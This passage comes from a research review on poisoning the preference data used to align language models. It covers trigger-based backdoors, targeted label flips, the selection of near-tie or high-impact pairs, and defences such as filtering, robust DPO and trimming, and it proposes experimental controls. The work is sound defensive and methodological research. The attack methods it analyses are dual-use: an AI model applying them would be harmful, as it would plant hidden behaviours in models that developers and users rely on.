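On HH-RLHF, injecting 1,000 pairs made the reward model favour the target almost as much as injecting 2,000 did, but gave much less control over tone. The 4.6% figure is therefore not a threshold, and smaller amounts might also have worked.

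Baumgärtner and colleagues varied the amount only for the reward model. *PoisonBench* varied it for finished language models, using HH-RLHF pairs that mention Tesla or Donald Trump after a trigger. The rule given earlier, that each doubling of the poisoned share adds about the same effect, is a misreading of its log-linear relationship. The fitted equation for Tesla on Llama-3-8b, with f as the frequency of mentions and r as the poisoned share, is

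log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplies the frequency by about four. On the curve, the frequency is 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The same attack would look weak in a study that stopped at 3% and overwhelming in one that continued to 5%.

None of this shows that noise in the ordinary labels helped the attack. The target may stand out because ordinary pairs rarely mention it. In the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, *PoisonBench* counts 56 mentions of Tesla in preferred replies and 53 in rejected ones. An error-free dataset on the same topics would contain just as few mentions, so it would do just as little to counteract the attack.

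A rare and consistent signal doesn't guarantee success either. With 3% of HH-RLHF poisoned, Llama-2-7b mentioned Starbucks in about 95% of its triggered replies but Tesla in only 4%. Both names were rare in the original data, and the noise in the other labels was the same.

Tone made a similar difference for Baumgärtner and colleagues. They had their language model write 32 replies to each prompt, trained it on the reply the reward model scored highest, and repeated this three times. On HH-RLHF, the wanted mention ended up in more than 99% of top-ranked replies for all six favourable attacks. For the unfavourable attacks, which used the same number of injected pairs, it ended up in between 0.6% and 75%.

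The reward model had also learnt to favour more than the named target. When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the poisoned model on HH-RLHF still preferred the altered reply 64% of the time. The unpoisoned model chose replies with the original targets 22% of the time. If it would have chosen the altered replies about as rarely, most of the attack's apparent effect was not specific to the target. Length may explain part of this, because the injected reply was longer in 77% of the test pairs.

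Experimenters can test whether noise inflates an attack without finding cleaner data. They can keep the injected pairs fixed, flip a further 10% or 20% of the ordinary labels at random, and retrain. If noise inflates the attack, the target should appear more often as they flip more of these labels.

### Behaviour that was there before the attack

The poisoned reward model preferred the injected reply slightly more often on SHP (89.8%) than on HH-RLHF (87.8%), but the attack had a much smaller effect on SHP. The unpoisoned SHP model already preferred that reply 64.7% of the time, so the attack added 25 points there, compared with 66 on HH-RLHF.

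Part of that difference comes from the 100% ceiling, since a model that starts at 64.7% can rise by only 35.3 points. The attack achieved 71% of the possible increase on SHP and 84% on HH-RLHF. The ranking is still reversed, but the gap is smaller than it is in the raw gains.

The final score clearly overstates the attack here, but it is less clear that label noise is the reason. Reddit voters may have liked something about the rewritten replies, or the reward model may have learnt an accidental pattern. Even a reward model trained on pure noise would choose the injected reply about half the time, so a final score is hard to interpret without the unpoisoned model's score on the same test.

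*PoisonBench* builds this subtraction into its definition of attack success:

attack success = frequency with trigger − frequency in the unpoisoned model

The subtraction hardly matters there, because the unpoisoned models almost never mention the targets. The highest count is 38 of 8,552 replies, or 0.4%.

The poisoned model's behavior without the trigger is a more important baseline. On Llama-2-13b, the Starbucks attack scored 25.2 points, but the poisoned model also mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its replies without the trigger. The trigger therefore added only about 9 points. *PoisonBench* reports these untriggered mentions separately, as a "stealthiness score", so a reader who looks only at attack success will miss them.

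RankPoison, the attack on response length mentioned earlier, shows how much the choice of baseline can change a claim. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and then ran PPO. In the triggered version, they flipped labels only on pairs where the question contained "How" and the shorter answer had won. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the unpoisoned model to 70.15% of test questions with the trigger and 54.37% of those without it.

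| Comparison for the 70.15% | Apparent effect |
|---|---|
| Zero, the baseline value listed in the paper | 70 points |
| Half, as expected if neither model tends to write more | 20 points |
| The poisoned model on questions without the trigger | 16 points |
| The same number of flips, chosen less carefully, with the trigger | 24 points |

The zero is misleading because it comes from comparing a model with itself, and a model can't give longer answers than itself. Two separately trained models with the same habits should each give the longer answer slightly less than half the time, since ties do not count as longer.

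The 54.37% is also a comparison with the unpoisoned model, so it does not show that the unpoisoned model already wrote long answers. The trigger's effect may have spread to questions without it, or the figure may reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The less careful attack, which picked at random from pairs in which the shorter answer had won, gave longer answers to only 37.62% of questions without the trigger. Neither attack flipped any pairs without the trigger, yet the two results differ by 17 points, slightly more than the apparent effect of the trigger.

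Average answer lengths can be corrected for differences that existed before poisoning. The unpoisoned model's answers to "How" questions averaged 3.0 tokens longer than its other answers (a token is a word or part of a word). After RankPoison, the difference was 9.7 tokens, so the attack added 6.7 tokens that were specific to the trigger. If Wang and colleagues had compared only the triggered answers before and after poisoning, they would have found an increase of 15.5 tokens, more than half of which also appeared on questions without the trigger.

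Researchers can check for this problem by testing both the unpoisoned and the poisoned model with and without the trigger. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the four results vary by chance.

### Attacks that push where the labels already lean

Labels can favour a behaviour such as writing longer replies even without an attack. On the helpful test pairs of HH-RLHF, Baumgärtner and colleagues found that choosing the longer reply matched the label 58.9% of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Wang and colleagues' unpoisoned reward model scored the longer reply higher in only 41.5% of test pairs, perhaps because refusals are often short.

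Suppose the training labels lean by the same amounts and an attacker flips 5% of all pairs, each time from a shorter winner to a longer one. The longer reply would then win 63.9% of pairs in the first dataset and 46.5% in the second. The attack adds five points in both, but longer replies win most pairs only in the first. A reader who looked only at the final preference for length would wrongly attribute the annotators' existing lean to the attack.

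Kusaka and colleagues ran a length attack of this kind on both datasets, flipping 5% of the labels and training with DPO. For each test prompt, they divided the increase in output length by the length of the unpoisoned model's output, so an average of 0.44 means outputs grew by an average of 44%. The table gives each average with its standard error.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
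| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7b | 1.08 ± 0.36 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
| Llama-2-13b | 1.63 ± 0.55 | 0.25 ± 0.01 |

The attack had a larger effect on HH-RLHF for every model, as we would expect if the labels' existing bias towards longer responses had helped it. But the order of the models reverses between the datasets, and this bias alone cannot explain the reversal because all three models trained on the same labels. The comparison for Phi is the most precise, and it also shows by far the smallest difference.

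The measure exaggerates growth in outputs that start short. If one output grows from 10 tokens to 100 and another stays at 200, the average increase is 450%, even though the total length rose by only 43%. Replies in HH-RLHF are short, and the preferred ones average 57 words. A few very short outputs could explain both the high averages and the large standard errors for the two Llama models. Kusaka and colleagues left out prompts where the unpoisoned model produced nothing, but outputs of a few tokens could still dominate the average.

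HH-RLHF is also larger, with 160,800 pairs compared with 73,907 in the version of PKU-SafeRLHF used in this experiment, so a 5% attack flips about 8,040 labels in HH-RLHF and 3,700 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Each model trained for three epochs, so models trained on HH-RLHF received more than twice as many updates and had more opportunity to move away from their starting behaviour.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests how much the results can vary for other reasons. Kusaka and colleagues replaced each attack with a smaller set of flips that should have had almost the same effect. For Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF, the new set had 8% fewer flips, yet the length increase rose from 0.25 to 0.37, a change as large as the difference between the datasets for Phi. For Phi on HH-RLHF, the new set had 30% fewer flips, and the length increase fell from 0.55 to 0.27.

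RankPoison is evidence that an attack can work without an existing lean in its favour. In the version without a trigger, the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, although the unpoisoned reward model had tended to choose shorter replies. Even the poisoned reward model chose the longer reply only 50.2% of the time.

The labels do lean towards longer replies, but nobody has shown that this inflated these results. Experimenters could test this by running the attack in both directions on the same dataset. If the lean matters, flipping a given number of labels to favour longer replies should change output length more than flipping the same number to favour shorter ones. Experimenters should report the change in tokens as well as the ratio, because length can grow by more than 100% but can't shrink by more than that.

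### Flips on near-ties

A small change in η is enough to reverse the majority on a near-tie, so an attack that uses near-ties might appear to achieve a lot with few flips. *PoisonBench* attacked UltraFeedback using pairs whose two responses had almost the same total score but differed on one quality, such as helpfulness. It flipped the labels so that training favoured the response that was worse on that quality. The flips covered 5% of the data, and every poisoned prompt carried a trigger.

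With the trigger, Llama-2-7b's average helpfulness score from the reward model ArmoRM fell from 56 to 17. Across 22 models, the drop ranged from 21 to 58 points. The same method lowered honesty by less than 12 points on every model. The honesty attack also used pairs with nearly equal totals, so near-ties alone do not make an attack strong.

These pairs were close only in overall quality. In the helpfulness attack, the two responses had average totals of 14.35 and 14.15 out of 20, but their helpfulness scores averaged 4.34 and 2.43 out of 5, so the flips reversed clear differences in the quality under attack. *PoisonBench* chose pairs with near-equal totals to make the flips harder to notice. It did not compare them with randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show whether this choice made the attack stronger.

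RankPoison normally uses only the quarter of pairs to which the unpoisoned reward model gives the most similar scores. When Wang and colleagues removed this restriction from the version without a trigger, the average answer length rose from 86 to 116 tokens. Restricting the attack to these near-ties weakened its effect on length but limited the side effects, with 9.9% of answers rated harmful instead of 16.7%. The unrestricted attack could also use pairs with larger differences in length, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of using near-ties.

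In the best-known result at a low flip rate, Pathmanathan and colleagues also avoided near-ties. They matched a random 4% attack with only 0.5% of the data by flipping the pairs that their unpoisoned model separated most clearly. But they compared the attacks using GPT-4 ratings without subtracting a baseline. Even with 0.1% of the data (about 43 pairs) poisoned at random, the rating after five epochs was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

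They also used a reward model trained on unpoisoned data to compare responses with and without the trigger. This comparison subtracts the poisoned model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The table gives the difference after five epochs, and a higher number means a stronger backdoor.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 |
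| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 |

Selection clearly helped, because the same number of random flips did almost nothing. But the selected 0.5% no longer matches a random 4%, producing about 80% of its effect on Llama 2 and only about half on Mistral and Gemma. The claim that DPO is vulnerable at 0.5% still holds, but the attack looks less efficient once the comparison includes a baseline.

A random attack needed about as much poisoned data under DPO as under PPO, so DPO is not unusually sensitive to every kind of poisoning. A lower β lets the trained model move further from its reference model, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that it made their backdoor stronger. A high score at a low flip rate may therefore reflect the choice of pairs, the number of epochs or a low β.

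To test whether near-ties inflate an attack, experimenters would need several labels per pair. They could then flip near-ties in one run and an equal number of clear pairs in another, choosing pairs with similar differences in the target behaviour, and compare both runs with one that flips the same number of pairs at random. A stronger effect from the near-ties would confirm that they inflate the attack.

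### Are attacks weaker on cleaner data?

If existing noise generally inflated attacks, the same attack should have a larger effect on HH-RLHF than on a dataset with fewer errors. *PoisonBench* allows a rough comparison between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, whose labels may be less noisy. Under DPO, the triggered attack lowered Llama-2-7b's helpfulness by 37.2 points on HH-RLHF and 39.2 on UltraFeedback, so the raw scores show no sign of inflation.

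Spill-over makes the comparison less certain. On UltraFeedback, the poisoned model's helpfulness without the trigger differed from the unpoisoned model's by only 0.2 points. On HH-RLHF it differed by 12.3 points, but *PoisonBench* does not give the direction. The trigger itself accounted for about 25 points on HH-RLHF if helpfulness fell, or nearly 50 if it rose, and the 39 points on UltraFeedback lie between the two. The prompts and the method of choosing pairs also differed, and *PoisonBench* does not state what share of HH-RLHF was poisoned in this test.

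On HH-RLHF, a version of DPO that corrects for random label errors had an average attack success over helpfulness and harmlessness of 28.6 points, close to the 30.0 under ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence against existing noise inflating the attack, because the correction can also increase the influence of planted labels and so hide any benefit from handling the ordinary errors better.

Shi and colleagues' targeted flips also did serious damage on safety data that seem to contain fewer label errors than HH-RLHF, so a strong attack does not require a very noisy dataset.

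One result in *PoisonBench* seems to support inflation, but it has another possible explanation. Keeping only the tenth of the preference data with the highest scores for instruction-following reduced the attack's effect on Llama-3-8b's helpfulness from 48.0 points to 8.4. The data was filtered after the poisoned pairs were planted, so the filter may have removed most of them. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to filter the data before planting the flips, then compare the attack's effect with its effect on an unfiltered sample of the same size and with the same number of flips.

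## Telling planted flips from ordinary errors

Researchers have developed many tools for finding or offsetting wrong preference labels. When used as a defence against poisoning, such a tool can improve the poisoned model without distinguishing planted flips from other wrong labels. In a noisy dataset, most of the errors it finds were there before the attack.

### What an error detector finds

Suppose an attacker reverses a random 1% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, and the defender has a detector that catches 90% of wrong labels and never flags a correct one. The table gives the results for two values of ε.

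| | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before the attack | 9,648 | 40,200 |
| Flips that make a right label wrong | 1,512 | 1,206 |
| Flips that correct an error | 96 | 402 |
| Wrong labels after the attack | 11,063 | 41,004 |
| Labels flagged | 9,957 | 36,904 |
| Planted flips among the flagged labels | 1,360 | 1,085 |
| Planted share of the flagged labels | 14% | 3% |

At an ε of 0.25, about 97 in every 100 flagged labels are ordinary errors. A detector that caught every wrong label would not raise the share of planted flips, because it would find more planted and ordinary errors in the same proportion. That share is p(1 − ε)/ε', and it reaches one half only when the flip rate p equals ε. False alarms lower it further, to about 2.6% at an ε of 0.25 if the detector also flags 5% of correct labels.

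The defender can't detect the attack by counting flags either. Without the attack, the detector would have flagged 36,180 labels at an ε of 0.25, only 2% fewer. To notice the difference, the defender would have to know ε to within half a percentage point, but re-labelling 1,000 pairs estimates it only to within about three points.

No error detector can find the 402 flips that corrected an existing error, because those labels are now right. As a result, the detector catches 90% of wrong labels but only 67% of the planted flips. Missing those 402 flips matters only in a targeted attack, where they still serve the attacker's goal.

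### Filtering out suspicious pairs

The simplest remedy is to clean the data before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Two of the methods have GPT-4o score both responses, six use reward models, and five use heuristics such as prompt complexity. Some remove the flagged pairs, while others reverse their labels. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on the results with DPO, and scored the models' responses with a separate reward model. They planted no flips, so any gain came from changes to the released data.

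The most reliable method flagged a pair when most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average reward.

| Dataset | As released | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the flagged labels worked worse than removing the pairs on all four datasets, and it halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the labels were simply wrong, reversing them should have worked at least as well, since it keeps more data. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. They also found that some of the flagged labels were correct.

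One of the rules of thumb doesn't use the labels at all and keeps the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and intentions, as tagged by a language model. On HH-RLHF, this raised the average reward to 6.72, beating five of the eight methods that used GPT-4o or reward models to judge the labels. An improvement after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter found wrong labels, and even weaker evidence that it found planted ones. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without a ground truth, they can't measure how many bad labels each method catches or how many good ones it removes.

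Filtering by committee relies on reward models agreeing on the correct label. It should catch many random flips on clear pairs, but it may miss an attack that favours a trait the reward models also score highly, such as length.

### Correcting for noise during training

Other methods keep all the pairs and change how the model learns from them. In robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, the loss on each pair becomes

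((1 − q) × L − q × L_reversed) / (1 − 2q)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss, L_reversed is the loss with the label reversed, and q is the assumed noise rate. At a q of 30%, this is 1.75L − 0.75L_reversed. If every label has the same independent 30% chance of being reversed, the distortions cancel on average, leaving the loss that the original labels would have given.

The right value of q depends on what the defender wants to recover. Setting q to the planted flip rate p recovers the dataset as released, including its ordinary errors. Correcting those errors too would require setting q to ε', which is 40% when p is 30% and ε is 25%. An experimenter knows p but not ε, and a real defender knows neither. Ordinary errors also cluster in near-ties, so no single rate describes them well.

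Yeh and Li also trained with robust DPO. On HH-RLHF as released, its average reward was 4.24, compared with 6.00 for ordinary DPO. Removing the pairs that the committee flagged raised robust DPO's average to 5.39. In this test, robust DPO's correction for label noise did not make filtering unnecessary, though the result also depends on the flip rate it assumes.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects each pair separately. During training, it compares the model's current margin in favour of the labelled winner with a running average. A margin well above the average suggests a correct label, one well below suggests a reversed label, and one near the average suggests a tie. It then uses this comparison to set three weights, which add up to 1, for the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that discourages a large margin. For the first 7% of training it uses ordinary DPO, because the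 margins are not yet informative.

This assumes the model has learnt enough from the correct labels to recognise the exceptions. If it has learnt the attacker's preference instead, the correct labels will look like the exceptions.

With 20% of the labels flipped, the weight for a reversed label averaged 0.47 on planted flips and 0.20 on untouched pairs. A planted flip received a higher weight than an untouched pair 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. Cho and colleagues also applied the method to 8,000 unflipped UltraFeedback pairs, where an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. A pair whose label the model disagreed with received a higher weight than one whose label it agreed with 78% of the time. The two tests used different data, but they suggest that the method finds ordinary disagreement about as well as planted flips.

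In another test, Cho and colleagues planted flips on pairs they call hard. At a flip rate of 5%, the weight for a reversed label averaged 0.07 on the planted flips and 0.28 on the untouched pairs. A defender who checked the most suspicious labels first would therefore have reached most of the planted flips late. If hard pairs are those where the model tends to disagree with the original label, flipping them would make the labels match the model's preferences, and some of the flips may have corrected errors.

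Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, leaves out some of the data during training. It matches each labelled response with the reward model's predictions for responses in the same batch. A match gets a high penalty when the texts differ in meaning or when the label and the prediction disagree. The method makes only the matches with the lowest penalties, up to a set share of the data, and ignores the rest. Pan and colleagues set that share to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate.

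The method assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores, so a wrong label will conflict with those around it. This is true of scattered random flips. But an attacker who reverses most labels on one topic would change the surrounding labels too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when adversarial noise resembles a systematic pattern in clean data.

They flipped 20% of the labels at random, then trained small networks on a frozen reward model's text features. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels.

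| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Pan and colleagues chose these datasets because Cleanlab flagged little noise in them, so most of the label noise in the test came from planted flips. They did not run this test on HH-RLHF or SHP, where Cleanlab flagged far more. On HH-RLHF, their rule would have ignored 39% of the data even without an attack.

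### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defence that removes pairs without trying to identify which labels are wrong. It uses their result that flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, which anyone can calculate in advance. The defender assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels and removes the K pairs whose flips would have the largest effect.

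In their main experiment, they flip 48,000 (30%) of 160,000 training pairs from SHP as a stress test. They train a log-linear policy on frozen text features and score it by its distance from a policy trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. To measure that distance, they give both policies the same 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 held-out prompts and calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models spread probability over the same options.

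The three attacks flip pairs at random, flip those with the largest effect, or choose flips that together push the policy towards the attacker's target. Some defences also include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
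| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming gives its best result against the highest-impact flips, cutting the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. In this test, the attacker and the defender rank the pairs by the same formula, so trimming removes exactly the 48,000 flipped pairs and leaves the same data as discarding those pairs without an attack. When Yang and colleagues discarded them from the unattacked data, the distance was also 0.018. The result is a best case for trimming, and an attacker who knew about the defence would have no reason to choose those pairs.

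Trimming gave almost no benefit against random flips. About 30% of the pairs it removed had flipped labels, the same proportion as in the whole dataset. Against the targeted attack, it removed 42% of the flipped pairs. About 27,800 flipped pairs remained among the 112,000 it kept, and it also discarded about 27,800 unflipped pairs that might have counteracted them. The resulting policy was further from the unpoisoned policy than the one trained with no defence.

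Smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs each from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback gave the same result. With 20% targeted flips, trimming alone increased the distance on all three datasets. When Yang and colleagues chose the amount of trimming that brought the policy closest to the unpoisoned one, the best amount was zero in eight of nine runs.

Robust DPO did best against random flips, the noise it was designed for, and worst against targeted ones. With q set to 30%, its correction multiplies the effect of each planted flip by 2.5.

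The penalty provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, cutting the distance from 0.289 to 0.130 without any trimming. The starting policy in this experiment had already learnt from the unflipped labels, so staying close to it preserved what it had learnt. A real defender might not have such a starting policy.

A second measure is the straight-line distance between the policies' parameters. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the unpoisoned policy, with the starting policy halfway between them. Yang and colleagues put the target about 40.3 from the unpoisoned policy, so the starting policy was about 20.2 away. Trimming with the penalty produced a policy 21.2 away, so by this measure a defender who skipped DPO altogether would have ended up slightly closer to the unpoisoned policy.

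### What closeness to the unpoisoned policy proves

Yang and colleagues state that their distance measure does not directly assess response quality. This limitation matters most when the unpoisoned data are very noisy.

SHP's ε is unknown. If it were 25%, about 12,000 of the 48,000 random flips would have corrected errors. To reach a distance of zero, a defence would have to undo the effects of both those corrections and the harmful flips.

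Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the unpoisoned policy gives the better one a probability of 75%. One defence raises this to 82% because it also removes ordinary errors. Another lets some of the attack through and ends at 67%. Both resulting policies are 0.015 from the unpoisoned policy, so the two defences get the same score.

As ε approaches 50%, the unpoisoned policy learns less about which responses are better, so a defence could match it perfectly and still produce a poor model. Closeness to the unpoisoned policy is most useful as evidence of quality when ε is low, or when a separate test has shown that the unpoisoned policy performs well.

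Experimenters could instead train the reference policy on re-judged labels, or have people compare the defended model's responses with those of the unpoisoned one. Both options would give a defence credit for removing ordinary errors. Removing those errors is useful to a developer, but counting it can make the defence look better at stopping attacks than it is.

### Subtracting the gain without an attack

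Suppose ε is 25% and an attacker flips 5% of the labels at random. The defender then removes the labels flagged by the detector described earlier, which catches 90% of wrong labels without false alarms. The table gives the share of the remaining labels that are wrong.

| | No attack | 5% random flips | Increase caused by the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 25.0% | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| Filter | 3.2% | 3.7% | 0.4 points |

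A study that reported only the attacked data would show the filter cutting wrong labels from 27.5% to 3.7%, a fall of about 24 points. Using the filter on the unpoisoned data would produce a fall of nearly 22 points. The flips add 2.5 points of wrong labels without the filter and 0.4 with it, so the filter's protection against them is about 2 points.

The comparison that exposes this is to apply the defence with no attack and subtract the gain:

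protection = (gain from the defence with the attack) − (gain from the defence without it)

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with PLC-DPO and compared its responses to 80 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. The PLC-DPO model won 66.9% of comparisons both with no training labels flipped and with 5% flipped, so its lead at 5% is not evidence that PLC-DPO protects against poisoning.

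The results at higher flip rates are more informative. With 30% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO still had a 61.9% win rate, only 5 points below its score with no flips. Dr.DPO, another version of DPO designed for noisy labels, fell from 53.1% to 33.8%. PLC-DPO's small decline, rather than its lead over ordinary DPO, suggests that it resists random flips.

The comparison is clearer on Nectar, another public preference dataset, because PLC-DPO had no advantage there before any labels were flipped, so the flips account for its whole lead. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods on the same labels each time. PLC-DPO won 50.0% of comparisons with no flips, 56.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 72.3% with 30% flipped.

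Even a gain without an attack doesn't prove that a method has removed ordinary errors, because the judge may favor the same kinds of responses as the method. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on unflipped UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 76.9% of comparisons when a Skywork reward model was the judge and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to the same 80 prompts.

The defence must also stay on in the comparison without an attack. Yang and colleagues list a distance of zero for trimming on unattacked data only because they set K to zero, which turns the defence off. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack has happened can't do that. The relevant figure is the 0.018 they found when they removed 48,000 pairs that nobody had flipped.

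## Setting up controls that separate the two

Running a defence on unflipped data shows how much of its gain is unrelated to the attack. Attack experiments need similar controls, and a single unpoisoned model is not enough, because the result can also depend on the random seed, the number of labels changed and the errors already in the data. Even research on label noise often starts by assuming that the original labels are correct. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, follows "standard practice" in assuming that the labelled winner is always the better response, and treats noise as a departure from that. The seven steps below are in the order an experimenter would carry them out.

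### Step 1: Fix the dataset version

The experimenter records the exact release, the number of pairs and every filter, because each of these can change ε. Preprocessing can also make some label flips irrelevant. Yang and colleagues cut each SHP prompt and response, taken together, to 256 tokens before converting the text into features. In 35,256 of their 160,000 training pairs, the two responses ended up with identical features, most likely because the prompt alone filled the 256 tokens, so flipping those labels has no effect on their model.

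A paper has probably skipped this step if it identifies its dataset only as "HH-RLHF" or "UltraFeedback", or if its number of pairs matches no public release, without explanation.

### Step 2: Relabel a random sample

Before flipping any labels, the experimenter has three annotators judge about 1,000 random training pairs. The annotators should not see the released label and should be able to answer "no preference". Their answers give an ε for this version of the data and show how many pairs are near-ties. Papers that skip this step usually report only the flip rate and call the released labels "clean".

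The new labels can also be biased. Language models are the cheapest way to relabel data, but Zhang and colleagues found that language-model judges consistently pick a winner where people are divided. Their judges also marked down models for refusing unsafe requests or asking what a vague prompt meant. An attack that made a model refuse more often could therefore look more harmful when scored by such a judge than when scored by a divided group of people.

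Human relabellers share tastes too, and three graduate students do not represent the public. A practical check is to calculate ε twice, once from human labels and once from a model's. If the conclusion holds for only one of the two values, it depends on the relabeller as well as the data.

### Step 3: Train several unpoisoned models

Two models trained on the same labels can differ by more than the effect reported for many attacks. Cho and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on unflipped UltraFeedback with three seeds and compared each model with the first. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, the average win rate was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If that average counts the first model as 50% against itself, the other two had win rates of about 39% and 35%. A study that treated one of those two as its poisoned model would have reported a loss of 11 or 15 points, even though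 no labels were flipped.

The small number of prompts explains part of this, but on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts the standard deviation was still 3.1 points. Simple models vary much less, so their spread can't be used to estimate the spread in a full language model. In ten runs with different random flips, Yang and colleagues' log-linear policy ended up 0.041 from the unpoisoned one, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

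Readers should be wary of a single baseline figure with no spread, or of error bars that reflect only the choice of test prompts.

Every condition should use the same seeds. Within a seed, Yang and colleagues gave all their methods the same data, attack and order of training examples, so chance differences partly cancel when the methods are compared. Cho and colleagues likewise used one corruption seed for all methods at a given flip rate. That makes the comparison fair, but a result based on one set of flips may not hold for others, so drawing new flips for each seed and sharing them across methods is better.

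### Step 4: Match the attack with random flips

A matched control flips as many labels as the attack does, but at random. Comparing it with the unpoisoned model shows how much damage random flips do, and comparing the attack with it shows how much targeting adds. When Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 SHP labels, the policy moved by 0.041 with random flips and 0.289 with targeted ones, so random flipping accounts for about 14% of the attack's effect. Without this control, researchers can attribute harm to the attacker's strategy that careless annotators would also have caused.

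Flipping the same number of labels at random doesn't guarantee an effect as strong as the targeted attack's. About 22% of those random flips would have landed on pairs with identical features, where they had no effect, while a targeted attacker had no reason to choose such pairs. The control should draw only from pairs that the attack could have used.

Attacks that change more than labels need further controls. For a trigger attack, the experimenter can add the same string to the same number of prompts and leave the labels unchanged. For an injection attack, the control is an equal number of ordinary pairs on the same subject.

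Jian and Yang (2026) give a good example of such controls in *DPOison-VL*. They attacked visual question-answering models by adding preference pairs with barely visible changes to the images, while keeping every label correct. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's wrong answer, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
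|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Added pairs with random image changes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Added pairs with crafted changes, chosen at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Full attack, with the most influential pairs | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

Random image changes had almost no effect, so the extra pairs alone did not cause the errors. The crafted changes caused most of the errors, and choosing the most influential pairs added only 6 or 7 points.

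After the attack, the model named the colour of *blue* cars correctly 97.8% of the time, up from 90.0%. It also reached 97.5% in the control with random image changes, so the extra pairs about blue cars probably caused the improvement. Jian and Yang did not vary label noise, so they tested the attack but not how it interacts with existing label errors.

### Step 5: Repeat the attack on a high-agreement subset

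This step needs a dataset with several labels per pair. Cho and colleagues divided MultiPref's 10,461 pairs into 4,413 where the annotators all agreed, 4,774 where they disagreed and 1,274 that most of them called a tie. An experimenter can run the attack on the 4,413 unanimous pairs and on 4,413 pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, flipping the same number of labels in each set.

The filtered and unfiltered datasets need to be the same size because more data usually improves a reward model, whatever the data's quality. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF's training set raised test accuracy by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. A study that compares a small filtered dataset with a large unfiltered one can't separate the effect of label agreement from the effect of size.

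Even when the samples are the same size, unanimous pairs tend to have easier prompts and larger margins than the comparison sample. An attack may therefore be weaker on them because the better responses are easier to recognise, rather than because fewer labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues also compared training on pairs with dissimilar responses against training on random samples of equal size. Models with at least a billion parameters hardly differed, but the 350-million-parameter model often did better when trained on the dissimilar pairs. Selecting pairs with dissimilar responses can therefore change a result by itself. Matching the unanimous pairs and the comparison sample on topic, length and similarity of responses would reduce this problem.

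A better comparison keeps every pair and changes only the labels. In one version, each pair is labeled with the majority's choice, and in the other, with the choice of one annotator picked at random. Both versions then have the same prompts, responses and margins, and the extra noise in the second comes from real disagreement. If the attacker flips only pairs whose label is the same in both versions, the planted labels are identical too.

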